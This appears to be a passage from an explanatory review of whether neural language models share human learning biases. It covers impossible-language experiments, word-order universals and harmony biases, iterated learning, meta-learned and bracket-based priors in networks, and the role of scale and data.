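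*Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 networks, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, all trained on translations of the same text. The more tokens a text was divided into, the lower its perplexity, with a correlation of −0.93. The total surprisal of a sentence showed no significant relationship with the number of tokens, characters or bytes, so it is a fairer measure, provided that the sentences mean the same in each language. Perplexity comparisons can also depend on wording, and *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) gives an example in which a different English paraphrase reverses which of two networks has the lower perplexity.

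Russian's higher perplexity therefore doesn't show that Russian is harder for GPT-2 to learn than scrambled English. The same doubt applies to Ziv and colleagues' clusters, and the Wikipedia articles they used also differed in content between languages. Comparing a language with its own shuffled version avoids the problem, because both contain the same tokens.

### Larger networks

All these studies used small networks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much larger ones in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on its English control.

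| Language | Small GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | +1.1% | −0.5% |
| Partial reversal | +9.9% | +6.9% |
| Even-odd | +30.3% | +15.0% |
| Word hop | +32.9% | +13.2% |
| Shuffle by length | +58.3% | +36.6% |
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% |

The gaps are smaller in the larger network, except for random shuffling. The two networks use different tokenisers, so comparisons within one model family are more reliable. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap for shuffling by length stayed at about 22 per cent from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, then fell to 17 per cent at 14 billion.

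Jia and colleagues think that larger networks rely less on grammar and more on meaning. A simpler explanation is that the models only had to learn how to rearrange a language they knew, because Llama and Qwen had already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text before they were trained further on the altered English. The results are therefore weak evidence about the biases the models had before they knew any language.

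### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored Kallini and colleagues' study, cited these experiments in an article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* as evidence that networks have biases aligned with human language. Several of the commentaries the journal published on the article dispute this claim.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that networks learn many impossible languages about as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are simply random or more complex. They add that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner must do badly on some languages, so it is no surprise that GPT-2 learns a few impossible ones slowly. In their view, its success on other impossible languages shows that it is not an adequate model of a human learner.

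Complexity probably explains part of the difficulty. A learner would need about 4,600 bits to memorise a separate random order for every sentence length up to 50 tokens. Reversal needs only one short rule, so a general preference for simple rules would favour it. But the even-odd rule is also short, and locality rather than complexity explains why Jia and colleagues' small GPT-2 had a perplexity 30 per cent higher on it and only 1 per cent higher on reversal.

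In their April 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald object that Bowers and Mitchell mention only two languages as harder than English, when all of those tested were harder. Both sides have a point, because English was always the easiest to learn but some of the gaps were tiny.

In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call these models useless for linguistics. They argue that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, which networks detect easily. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) want to use such mismatches. They propose changing networks step by step, for example by limiting their nearly perfect memory for earlier words, until they better separate possible from impossible languages. Researchers could then ask whether a similar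 limit shapes human learning, but they would have to say exactly how a network's memory corresponds to a person's.

### Can people learn an impossible language?

Raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, so the direct evidence comes from adults. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with invented ones. Under the invented rules, for example, learners had to form a question by reversing the word order of the statement and negate a sentence by putting the negative word after the third word.

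According to Mitchell and Bowers, the learners mastered both the real and the invented rules but responded faster with the real ones. In brain scans, learning the real rules was associated with activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, while people who did better on the invented rules tended to show less activity there.

Futrell and Mahowald emphasise the accuracy. People learned the impossible Italian about as well and as quickly as real Italian, so it seems unreasonable to dismiss networks for doing the same. Bolhuis and colleagues, including Moro, emphasise the scans, which they take to show that the human brain distinguishes the two kinds of language.

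These readings are compatible if adults can solve an unnatural rule as a puzzle, using abilities other than those they use to learn language. In that case, the experiment shows that success at learning a rule is too crude a test for people as well as networks, but it doesn't show that a child could acquire the impossible Italian as a first language. Adults also don't always succeed. In an earlier experiment by Neil Smith and colleagues, neither a man with an exceptional talent for languages nor a group of ordinary adults learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence.

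Networks seem to use much the same mechanisms for natural and unnatural rules. Kallini and colleagues took a network's internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject, inserted it into the same sentence with a singular subject, and checked whether the network then predicted a plural marker. Doing this at every layer and position showed that information about number took a similar route to the marker whether the marker came directly after the verb or four words later. Mitchell and Bowers also found that the weights their networks used for natural and unnatural sentences overlapped substantially. Weights and brain regions are not directly comparable, but these findings fit better than the networks' scores alone with the view that networks lack a separate system for natural grammar.

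### A human-like bias or the human bias?

Futrell and Mahowald claim only that networks have some biases that suit human language; they say that current networks do not share all human biases. The results for shuffled text support this claim, at least for the setups that Kallini and Xiulin Yang used. Bowers and Mitchell's evidence counts against the stronger claim that networks have the same biases as children. A network could easily have a locality bias without having whatever keeps rules based on counting words out of human languages.

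Reversed English is also a doubtful test of the stronger claim. It still has phrases, and like Hixkaryana, it puts objects before verbs and subjects last. Kallini and colleagues think its treatment of pronouns would be unnatural, but a network that learns it easily has not learned something very different from a human language.

Word hop seems a better test because its rule depends on counting, but the comparison with its control mixes up counting with distance. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the control puts the marker right next to the verb. A network with only a locality bias would therefore find word hop harder than the control.

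Hunter suggests a control in which the marker comes at the end of the phrase that follows the verb, often its object. The counting rule would produce *He clean the bookshelf that is* S *messy*, and the phrase rule would produce *He clean the bookshelf that is messy* S. Here the phrase rule puts the marker farther from the verb, so a network that relied only on distance should do better with the counting rule. A network that learned the phrase rule faster from such sentences would share a bias that linguists have long attributed to children.

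## Do patterns shared by the world's languages require biases specific to language?

Researchers can use invented languages to test what is hard to learn, but the languages people speak are evidence too. If children find some kinds of grammar easier than others, the easier kinds should be more common. In the early 1960s the linguist Joseph Greenberg compared 30 languages and listed the patterns they shared. According to his Universal 18, a language that puts adjectives before nouns (*red birds*) also puts numerals before nouns (*three birds*).

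Greenberg found no exceptions, but larger surveys have. Culbertson, Franck and colleagues (2020), in *A learning bias for word order harmony*, give these counts for 965 languages:

| | Adjective before noun | Adjective after noun |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral before noun | 251 (English) | 168 (French, Hebrew) |
| Numeral after noun | 37 (Sinhala) | 509 (Thai) |

In 79 per cent of these languages, the noun is on the same side of both words, a pattern linguists call harmonic. Only 37 languages have a combination that about 163 would have if the two orders were independent.

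These counts don't prove that learners have a bias. Italian and Spanish share their word order because both come from Latin, and neighbouring languages influence each other. Researchers therefore look for the same preferences in the laboratory.

### Learning from a mixture

Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre (2012), in *Learning biases predict a word order universal*, taught English-speaking students an invented language with ten nouns, five adjectives and five numerals. Every phrase paired a noun with one adjective or one numeral. Each of four groups learned a different combination of word orders from the table, hearing those orders 70 per cent of the time and the opposite orders 30 per cent of the time, at random. The students then described pictures in the new language.

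People who hear such a mixture often regularise it, using the more common form even more often than they heard it. The researchers expected students to do this most when the dominant combination suited their biases. Both harmonic groups heard the dominant orders 70 per cent of the time and used them about 80 per cent of the time. The group with the French combination regularised significantly less. The group with the rare combination didn't regularise at all, mainly because they usually put numerals after nouns less often than they had heard.

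### Two biases in one prior

Culbertson and Smolensky (2012), in *A Bayesian Model of Biases in Artificial Language Learning*, modelled these results with a learner whose prior combines a regularisation bias and a substantive bias. The regularisation bias favours grammars with little variation, whatever the word order, while the substantive bias favours particular word orders.

The calculation is easiest to follow in a later version by Culbertson, Smolensky and Wilson (2013), in *Cognitive Biases, Linguistic Universals, and Constraint-Based Grammar Learning*. In simplified notation, *h* is the pressure to put both kinds of word before the noun, and *n* is any extra pressure on numerals alone:

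P(adjective before noun) = f(h)

P(numeral before noun) = f(h + n)

where f(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A language that uses the English order 70 per cent of the time needs only *h* = 0.85, with *n* at zero. The rare combination needs *h* = 0.85 and *n* = −1.7, which puts adjectives first 70 per cent of the time and numerals first 30 per cent of the time. The French combination needs the same values with both signs reversed.

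The substantive bias multiplies a grammar's prior by e^(−κn²), which penalises both non-harmonic combinations. If *n* is negative, it also multiplies the prior by e^(−λn²), so the rare combination is penalised twice. The regularisation bias multiplies the prior by [p(1 − p)]^(−γ) for each kind of word, where *p* is the probability that it comes before the noun. This factor grows as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The constants κ, λ and γ set the strength of the biases, and the researchers estimated them from the students' answers.

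Both biases are soft, but the same formula can describe hard ones. An infinite λ would make the rare combination impossible to acquire, and an infinite κ would leave only the two harmonic types, as in the traditional head-direction parameter.

Culbertson and colleagues call the regularisation bias plausibly domain-general and the substantive bias language-specific, but both labels are open to doubt. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, found two independent sources of regularisation, a general one that depends on mental load and one triggered by linguistic material. Harmony could come from a general preference for simplicity, since "the noun comes last" is one rule and the French combination needs two.

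In *Bias, innateness and domain specificity*, the linguist Simon Kirby (2004) explains why such labels are hard to trust. He points out that a linguist who infers a bias from patterns across grammars will almost inevitably describe it in grammatical terms, while a psychologist who studies other kinds of learning will describe it differently. The model's penalty refers to numerals because the data were about numerals. Its fit to the data doesn't show that learners have a bias about numerals as such.

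### Could English explain the results?

Goldberg (2013), in *Substantive learning bias or an effect of familiarity?*, accepts that people prefer harmony but considers that preference general, not specific to language. Only the difference between the two non-harmonic groups seemed to need a linguistic bias. That difference was weak and only marginally significant overall, although the groups differed significantly on numerals.

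Goldberg thinks the students' knowledge of English explains the result. English speakers often hear an adjective after the word it describes, as in *something blue* or *She painted it blue*. They hardly ever hear a numeral after the word it counts, because the numeral in a phrase like *Chapter 3* is part of a name and doesn't count chapters. In her sample of constructions from a large corpus, adjectives in this position outnumber such numerals by over 200 to 1, though adjectives are only about twice as common as numerals overall. Some students may also have known Spanish or Hebrew, which have the same combination as French.

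The students could also have learned to expect harmony from English, which is harmonic, so later experiments tested other learners. Culbertson and Newport (2015), in *Harmonic biases in child learners*, taught a smaller version of the language to English-speaking children aged six and seven. Culbertson and colleagues then tested the three other groups in the table below. The table counts people by the orders they used most, whatever they had been taught, and omits a few who had no clear preference.

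| Learners | Harmonic | Non-harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking children | 40 | 7 |
| French- and Hebrew-speaking children | 71 | 16 |
| French- and Hebrew-speaking adults, nearly all with English | 120 | 36 |
| English-speaking adults with a language such as French or Spanish | 33 | 25 |

The second row is the strongest evidence for a harmony bias, because these children's own languages are not harmonic. Most of the French-speaking children put the noun first in both kinds of phrase, although French puts numerals before nouns. Adults were more influenced by the languages they knew. Of the 120 adults in the third row, 82 preferred the English orders. The preference for harmony in the last row was not statistically significant.

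The evidence for a separate bias behind Universal 18 is much weaker. English-speaking children did not dislike the rare combination more than the French one. Culbertson and Newport think the children's strong preference for harmony probably hid the difference, but Goldberg's explanation would also fit this result if children have had too little experience of phrases like *something blue*.

In the three later groups, only 20 of 308 people preferred the rare combination, compared with 57 who preferred the French one. But everyone in these groups spoke a language with the French combination, so familiarity could explain this too. Speakers of a language like Sinhala, which has the rare combination, would provide a fairer test.

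### When each learner teaches the next

Children who grow up with a non-harmonic language have little trouble with its word order. In recordings of five French children up to the age of three, Culbertson and colleagues found no order errors in 258 phrases with numerals and six in 704 phrases with adjectives. It may seem surprising that a bias this easy to overcome could affect most of the world's languages.

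Learners' biases could shape the world's languages through iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's input. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied chains of Bayesian learners who share a prior. They proved that if each learner samples a language from the posterior, choosing each with the probability she assigns to it, then over many generations the frequency of each language converges to its prior probability. The same year Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed that if learners instead always pick the most probable language, a weak bias can produce a nearly universal pattern.

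Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and learners give A a prior probability of 60 per cent. Speakers of each language use its typical word order in 90 per cent of phrases and the other language's order in the rest. Each learner hears two phrases from one speaker of the previous generation.

Learners who pick the most probable language choose A if both phrases have A's order, and B if both have B's. If they hear one of each, the evidence is balanced and the prior decides for A. A child of an A speaker therefore switches to B only if she hears two untypical phrases, which has a probability of 0.1² = 1 per cent. A child of a B speaker switches to A unless both phrases are typical of B, a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. The shares stop changing when equal numbers switch each way:

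share of A × 0.01 = share of B × 0.19

This happens when A has 95 per cent of the speakers. For learners who sample, the two switching rates are about 8.8 and 13.3 per cent, which balance when A has exactly 60 per cent of the speakers. In the next table, everyone starts out speaking B.

| Generation | Speakers of A if learners sample | Speakers of A if learners pick the most probable |
|---|---|---|
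| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 43% | 64% |
| 10 | 55% | 85% |
| 20 | 60% | 94% |
| Eventually | 60% | 95% |

For learners who pick the more probable language, the strength of the bias hardly matters. Priors of 51 per cent and 98 per cent for A both lead to 95 per cent of speakers using A. The weaker prior is enough to break every tie in favour of A, and the stronger one, at odds of 49 to 1, is still outweighed by two phrases typical of B, which favour B by 81 to 1. Someone who observed the 95 per cent could not tell which prior the learners had, so a strong universal is not evidence of a strong bias.

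Amplification is not guaranteed, either. If each learner hears three phrases, there are no ties, and the majority favours one language by at least 9 to 1. That outweighs the 60 per cent prior, so the two languages end up equally common. The lack of a universal therefore doesn't prove that learners have no bias.

Real children learn from many people and hear far more than three phrases, so these percentages are not predictions about actual languages. Culbertson and colleagues suggest that the harmony bias matters mainly when speakers already vary, for example because two languages are in contact. They predict that harmonic languages will influence non-harmonic neighbours more than the reverse. Researchers could test this prediction using historical records.

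### Did languages adapt to people?

In *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008), Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater use cultural transmission to argue against Universal Grammar. In their view, forms survive when they are easy to learn and use, so languages come to fit the general limits of human memory, perception and thought. Children guess right about grammar, they argue, because earlier children with the same limits shaped it. They also argue that languages change too quickly for genes to have adapted to their arbitrary details.

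Clark Barrett, Willem Frankenhuis and Andreas Wilke replied that genes can adapt to a changing culture, and that only evidence can settle whether they did so for language. Their objection to ruling out such adaptations in advance is fair, but it shows only that language-specific biases could have evolved. Goldberg doubts that a bias against combining the word orders of *red birds* and *birds three* would have helped anyone survive, and Dupre similarly questions the advantage of a head-direction parameter. A nativist could answer that the bias is a by-product of some useful trait, but would then have to identify that trait.

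Explanations based on general cognition also need a specific mechanism. Non-harmonic orders can strain memory by separating related words, but Culbertson and colleagues point out that this happens only in longer phrases such as *two black cats*. Their learners produced only two-word phrases and still preferred harmonic orders. A preference for simple rules explains that result better than a limit on memory. This explanation assumes that learners already treat adjectives and numerals as similar kinds of word, and the experiments don't show where that grouping comes from.

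### Do language models share the preference?

In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) tested whether a network would develop a different preference, about the order of several words that modify the same noun. In *these two fluffy dogs*, *fluffy* describes the dogs, *two* gives the number of fluffy dogs and *these* identifies which two are meant. The word order matches the order in which the meanings combine, with the adjective closest to the noun and *these* farthest away. The mirror image, *dogs fluffy two these*, also matches it. In one survey, 472 of 576 languages had an order of this kind.

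People seem to expect adjectives to be closest to the noun, followed by numerals and then demonstratives (words like *these*). In a 2014 experiment by Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger, English speakers learned phrases in which a single adjective, numeral or demonstrative followed the noun. When asked to combine these modifiers, they tended to put them in the reverse of the English order rather than keep it. Later studies found the same preference even in people whose own language goes against it.

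Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained transformers of three sizes on 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia, after rewriting every noun phrase that contained more than one modifier, such as a demonstrative or numeral, so that only one remained. They then tested the networks on pairs of phrases like *these two dogs* and *two these dogs*. The smallest networks scored the normal order higher in 76 per cent of pairs and the largest in 70 per cent, both significantly above chance.

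The networks' preference was strongest for demonstratives with numerals, at 94 per cent in the two smaller sizes. It was weakest for demonstratives with adjectives, the combination for which people's preference is usually strongest. One proposed general explanation is that adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numerals or demonstratives are, so learners put adjectives nearer the noun. The training text contained these associations, but they predicted the networks' choices only 52 to 54 per cent of the time.

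The networks had an easier test than the people because they judged English phrases in English order, so what they had learned about how English phrases usually begin could have helped them. The filter ignored *the*, which left phrases like *the two dogs* in the text, and a network that treated *these* like *the* would put it first. That would not explain why the networks also tended to put numerals before adjectives.

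The result is good evidence that a learner without built-in grammar can acquire this preference from English, even without direct examples. It doesn't show that people acquire it in the same way. It also doesn't explain why so many languages have the pattern, because the networks learned from text by people who already followed it, and other parts of English may contain traces of the same preference. A more direct test would train a chain of networks, the first on a language with random modifier order and each later one on the output of the one before. If the human order emerged, it would not require a bias specific to language.

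## Which biases help a learning system, and when does data replace them?

A learner's biases are hard to infer from what it learns. Researchers can instead give a neural network a known bias and compare it with one that is otherwise the same.

### Starting weights that learn languages quickly

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, transferred a bias from a Bayesian model to a neural network. Their starting point was a Bayesian learner that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi (2022) described in *One model for the learning of language*. It can learn small artificial languages from a handful of examples, but one such language can take it up to seven days, so it could not cope with millions of words of English. McCoy and Griffiths proceeded in three steps:

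1. They defined a prior over artificial languages built from a few operations, such as joining, choosing and repeating symbols. For example, "A, then one or more Cs, then F or B" allows *ACF* and *ACCB*. Languages with shorter descriptions were more probable.
2. They drew 25,000 languages at random from this prior.
3. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the starting weights of the original network so that a new copy would learn that language better.

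The third step is a kind of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In simplified form:

new starting weights = old starting weights − γ × slope of the copy's test error

Here γ sets the size of the change, and the slope measures how the copy's error after training depends on its starting weights.

A network's starting weight can act as a soft bias, which slows the learning of unusual languages but doesn't prevent it. In a network with a single weight, each training step might move the weight a fifth of the way towards the right value. If a language needs a weight of 6, a network that starts at 0 takes 12 steps to get within 0.5 of it. If most languages need weights between 4 and 6, meta-learning will move the start to about 5, and the same language then takes 4 steps. An unusual language that needs −6 takes 14 steps from the new start, compared with 12 from 0.

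McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages left out of the meta-learning. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner and took at most five minutes per language. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples. Training a network on all 25,000 languages together, without the copies, worked much less well.

They then trained both networks on 8.6 million words of speech to children. The network with the distilled bias reached a perplexity of 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of less than half a per cent. The bias could matter more with less text. In a preprint of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that small networks trained on a thirty-second of the text reached 51.2 with the bias and 57.4 without it. Large networks trained on half the text reached 22.7 with the bias and 23.4 without it. Doubling the text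 lowered the ordinary large network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75, about five times the reduction from adding the bias.

On four sets of minimal pairs, the bias raised scores by about 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. As expected, since repetition was one of the operations in the prior, the clearest gains were on sentences with repeated structure, such as *The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue*. Without these sentences, the gain disappeared on one set.

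*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the paper, disputes that the simulations show rapid learning of English. I think the comment is right, since the ordinary network did nearly as well on the same text. The result for artificial languages is much stronger.

### Did the network acquire the intended bias?

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested whether the network had acquired a preference for simple languages. They meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. If meta-learning transferred that preference, the second group should have generalised worse, but the two groups did equally well.

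Networks meta-trained on a single language, such as one with the strings *abc*, *aabbcc*, *aaabbbccc* and so on, learned other languages at least as well as networks meta-trained on 5,000 languages. Goodale and colleagues think the networks had acquired a mechanism for counting, which this language requires and which is useful for many others. Meta-training on languages that need no counting helped little, and the benefit also vanished in a type of network that can't learn to count in this way. This evidence is indirect, because Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for a counter.

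McCoy and Griffiths had offered evidence that the intended bias was transferred. When they removed repetition from the prior, the resulting networks were worse at languages with repetition. But without repetition, strings have a limited length and require little counting, so this result also fits the counting explanation.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object to the word "prior" because a Bayesian prior influences learning throughout, whereas meta-learning changes only where learning starts. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each small sample after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the networks got better on their training strings and worse on new ones.

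They also tested longer strings. In one language, every string is some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 *a*s, the network correctly predicted where a string ends for up to 38 *a*s and failed on every longer string. The Bayesian learner gets every length right. The original test missed this difference because it used only the 25 most frequent strings, which tend to be short.

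So the network generalised beyond its examples but did not learn the exact rule. In this sense its inductive bias is useful, though different from the Bayesian model's.

The bias is also probably not specific to language. McCoy and Griffiths chose their operations with human grammar in mind, but joining, repeating and counting are useful for many other things. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied the same method to concept learning in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that children get their biases through meta-learning.

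### Learning brackets before English

A simpler way to change a network's starting weights is to train it on something else first. In 2020 Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky showed that recurrent networks predicted human language better if they had first trained on music, computer code or sequences of brackets.

Brackets can imitate the way phrases fit inside other phrases. In the sequence ( [ { } ] ), the last bracket to open is the first to close. Subjects and verbs pair up the same way in *The dog that the cat that the boy fed chased barked*, where *the boy* goes with *fed*, *the cat* with *chased* and *the dog* with *barked*.

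But brackets whose links can cross, as in ( [ ( ] ) ), seem to be more helpful practice than perfectly nested ones. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found this when they compared the two in 2023, and in 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues also got their best results with crossing brackets. They trained a network with a billion weights on brackets and then on English. It did as well as a network trained on 1.6 billion tokens of English alone, with a third less training. Parts of the first network that formed during the bracket training remained important for its grammar.

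This is a large reduction, but it involves far more text than children get. A third of 1.6 billion tokens is over 500 million, many times what a child hears by age five.

The networks also may not have learned anything about grammar from the brackets. To check nested brackets, a learner has to remember the order in which they opened. If bracket pairs can cross freely, it only needs to count how many brackets of each type are open. A network could therefore learn to keep track of several things at once without learning that phrases fit inside other phrases.

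*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares training on brackets with training on tasks that have no grammar, such as turning 1 2 2 into 1 2 by removing the repeated number. As the title indicates, the benefit persists in larger networks but does not come from a learned bias about grammar. This would also explain why music helped.

The size of the benefit is disputed too. According to *What Survives the Reset* (2026), training on brackets is no better than training on human language with the same amount of computation. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tested English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish, concludes that training on brackets doesn't always help. A company with unlimited text may therefore do better to skip the brackets. But a bias that requires extra computation and no extra speech could still be valuable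 to a learner with a fixed amount of speech.

### Three biases and four hard cases

Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested three biases on PoSH-Bench, their benchmark for questions, islands, binding and *wanna*. They trained small transformers for ten passes over 10 million words of text. Before this, they trained one group of the networks on crossing brackets for 2,000 steps.

A second group of networks had a bias towards grammatical structure. The researchers trained the attention mechanism, which controls how much each earlier word affects the network's predictions, to favour words that are close together in the sentence's syntactic tree. In *The keys to the cabinet are here*, *keys* is four places before *are* but directly linked to it in the tree, because *keys* is the subject. *Cabinet* is right next to *are* but three links away.

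In the third group, the researchers limited the networks' memory early in training. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children may learn grammar better because they can't remember much at once. To imitate this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word:

penalty = distance in words × 0.6ᵗ

Here *t* is the number of the pass through the text. Because attention depends exponentially on these scores, the penalty has a dramatic effect at first and almost none at the end. For a word ten places back, the effect is:

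| Pass (*t*) | Penalty | Attention weight is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

On broad grammar tests such as BLiMP, the networks with syntactic trees did best, followed by those with limited memory. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and no bias helped with everything. Trees helped with questions and binding but not islands. Brackets combined with limited memory helped with islands.

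Xiulin Yang and colleagues describe two of the biases as linguistic and one as domain-general. The limit on memory is clearly general, since it would apply to any sequence. The trees are clearly linguistic, but they give the network more than a bias, because they came from a program that could already analyse English sentences. The network therefore received information about English that a child would have to work out, and its success doesn't show that a child could do the same with only an innate expectation that sentences have trees. I would call the brackets general, given the results with music and with tasks that have no grammar.

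The experiment shows that a bias can improve a network's grammar in general while bringing only small gains on PoSH-Bench, which tests the sentences on which the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument relies. These kinds of bias may still be useful for such sentences, because the researchers tried only one version of each, in one size of network, and a different version might have worked better. They also suggest that a learner may need several biases at once.

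### How images replaced a built-in bias

The best-known case of data replacing a bias comes from computer vision. For most of the 2010s, the leading image-recognition systems were convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filter to every part of an image, which builds in assumptions about neighbouring pixels and recurring patterns.

These assumptions reduce the number of weights the network has to learn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Connecting all of them to each of 50,176 outputs would take about 7.6 billion weights, whereas a three-by-three filter produces the same number of outputs with 27.

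In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. It divides the image into patches and lets any patch affect any other from the first layer on. It must therefore learn from examples which patches are neighbours and that a cat is a cat whether it appears on the left or the right.

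The transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network when both were trained on 9 million images from a large collection, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more from the same collection. The convolutional network's bias helped when images were scarce, but with enough images the transformer could learn the same regularities, along with others that convolutional filters made harder to represent.

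Hugo Touvron and colleagues soon complicated this result when they trained competitive vision transformers on only about 1.3 million images, partly by using altered copies of each one. If a picture of a cat and a shifted copy have the same label, the network can learn that position doesn't affect the label. The researchers had moved some of the bias from the network's design into its training data. They also used a convolutional network as a teacher, which passed on some of its biases.

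In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and found that they matched the accuracy of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. So the transformers' earlier advantage with large datasets did not prove that the convolutional bias is harmful at that scale.

Data could replace this bias because ordinary photographs contain so much evidence about it. Cats appear in every part of the frame, so each new photograph helps show that position is unimportant. Data replaces a grammatical bias less easily if the sentences that would reveal the rule are rare.

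### Scale and soft preferences

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computation overtake it as computers become cheaper. Chess programs won by searching through enormous numbers of moves rather than by using experts' ideas about strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers should build in methods for discovering things, above all search and learning, instead of what people have already discovered.

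Goodale and colleagues describe a preference for scale over purpose-built designs as the new orthodoxy in neural network research. This preference has served engineers very well, but it depends on computation becoming cheaper and, for learning systems, on more data being available. A child's brain does not double in speed every few years, and she cannot get a trillion more words to learn from. Sutton's argument therefore explains why engineers may do well to leave grammar out of their systems, but it is not evidence about whether children have innate grammatical constraints.

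Learning systems still have biases when they are scaled up. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that even a general method has to prefer some generalisations to others. Mingard, Rees and Louis (2025) accordingly treat the success of very large networks as a question about inductive bias.

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends giving a model a very large hypothesis space and a soft preference for simple solutions, rather than restricting it to a few hypotheses. One of his examples is fitting a curve with many terms while penalising the more complicated terms more heavily.

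Suppose a curved line reduces the squared error by 0.04 per data point compared with a straight one, but adds 2 to the penalty. With 10 points, the curve reduces the total error by only 0.4, so the learner keeps the straight line. With 100 points, the curve reduces it by 4, so the learner switches to the curve, which a learner restricted to straight lines could never do.

In 2022, Nate Gruver and colleagues found that trained vision transformers could respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, even though convolution was designed for this purpose. A flexible learner can thus learn from data a regularity that its designers could have built in.

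Wilson's argument, applied to language, favours a Universal Grammar that consists of preferences rather than a fixed list of parameters. A child with such preferences could learn quickly when her language followed the usual patterns and still learn an exception given enough evidence. The network with distilled starting weights is an attempt to combine these two abilities.

A hard restriction can still be better when it is correct and data are scarce, as with the stress rule in Börschinger and Johnson's experiments. Wilson's argument also does not establish which preferences a child has. A soft preference for particular kinds of phrase would be just as specific to language as a hard rule about them.

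### What does a high score with vast data prove?

Xiulin Yang and colleagues also tested two models trained on much more text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on all nine parts of PoSH-Bench and above 95 per cent on seven. For the older GPT-2, the comparison is easier to interpret, because it has the same design as their own transformer:

| | Transformer, 100 million words | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text |
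|---|---|---|
| Islands | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Questions | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| *Wanna* | 92.1% | 43.6% |

More data helps only if it contains the relevant evidence. More text greatly improved the scores for islands and questions, without any change in the network's design. But the score for *wanna* fell by half, probably because GPT-2 learned mostly from written text, where the word is rare.

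GPT-5.4's scores show that neural networks can learn these distinctions, but not that they can do so without far more language than a child gets. Goodale and colleagues estimate that modern language models need between 100,000 and a million times as much language as children do. GPT-5.4's training text presumably also included explicit negative evidence, in linguistics articles that mark such sentences as ungrammatical.

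Learning efficiency, or how much a learner can get from a given amount of data, therefore remains an open question. Comparing only final scores would miss the difference in efficiency that biases are supposed to explain.

Researchers have made some progress with fixed amounts of text. In their BabyLM work, Shuxing Yang and colleagues hid more of the nearby words so that their network had to use information from earlier in the text. Together with other training changes, this raised their average score from 42.02 to 42.25. The gain is small, but Futrell and Mahowald rightly warn against assuming that the limits of today's models are limits in principle.

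McCoy and Griffiths propose a more direct test. Researchers could give some networks only general biases and others biases specific to language, then train them all on the same speech that children hear and see which learn most like children. They would also have to check that each network had acquired the intended bias. Goodale and colleagues found that a network trained to prefer simple languages may have learned to count instead.
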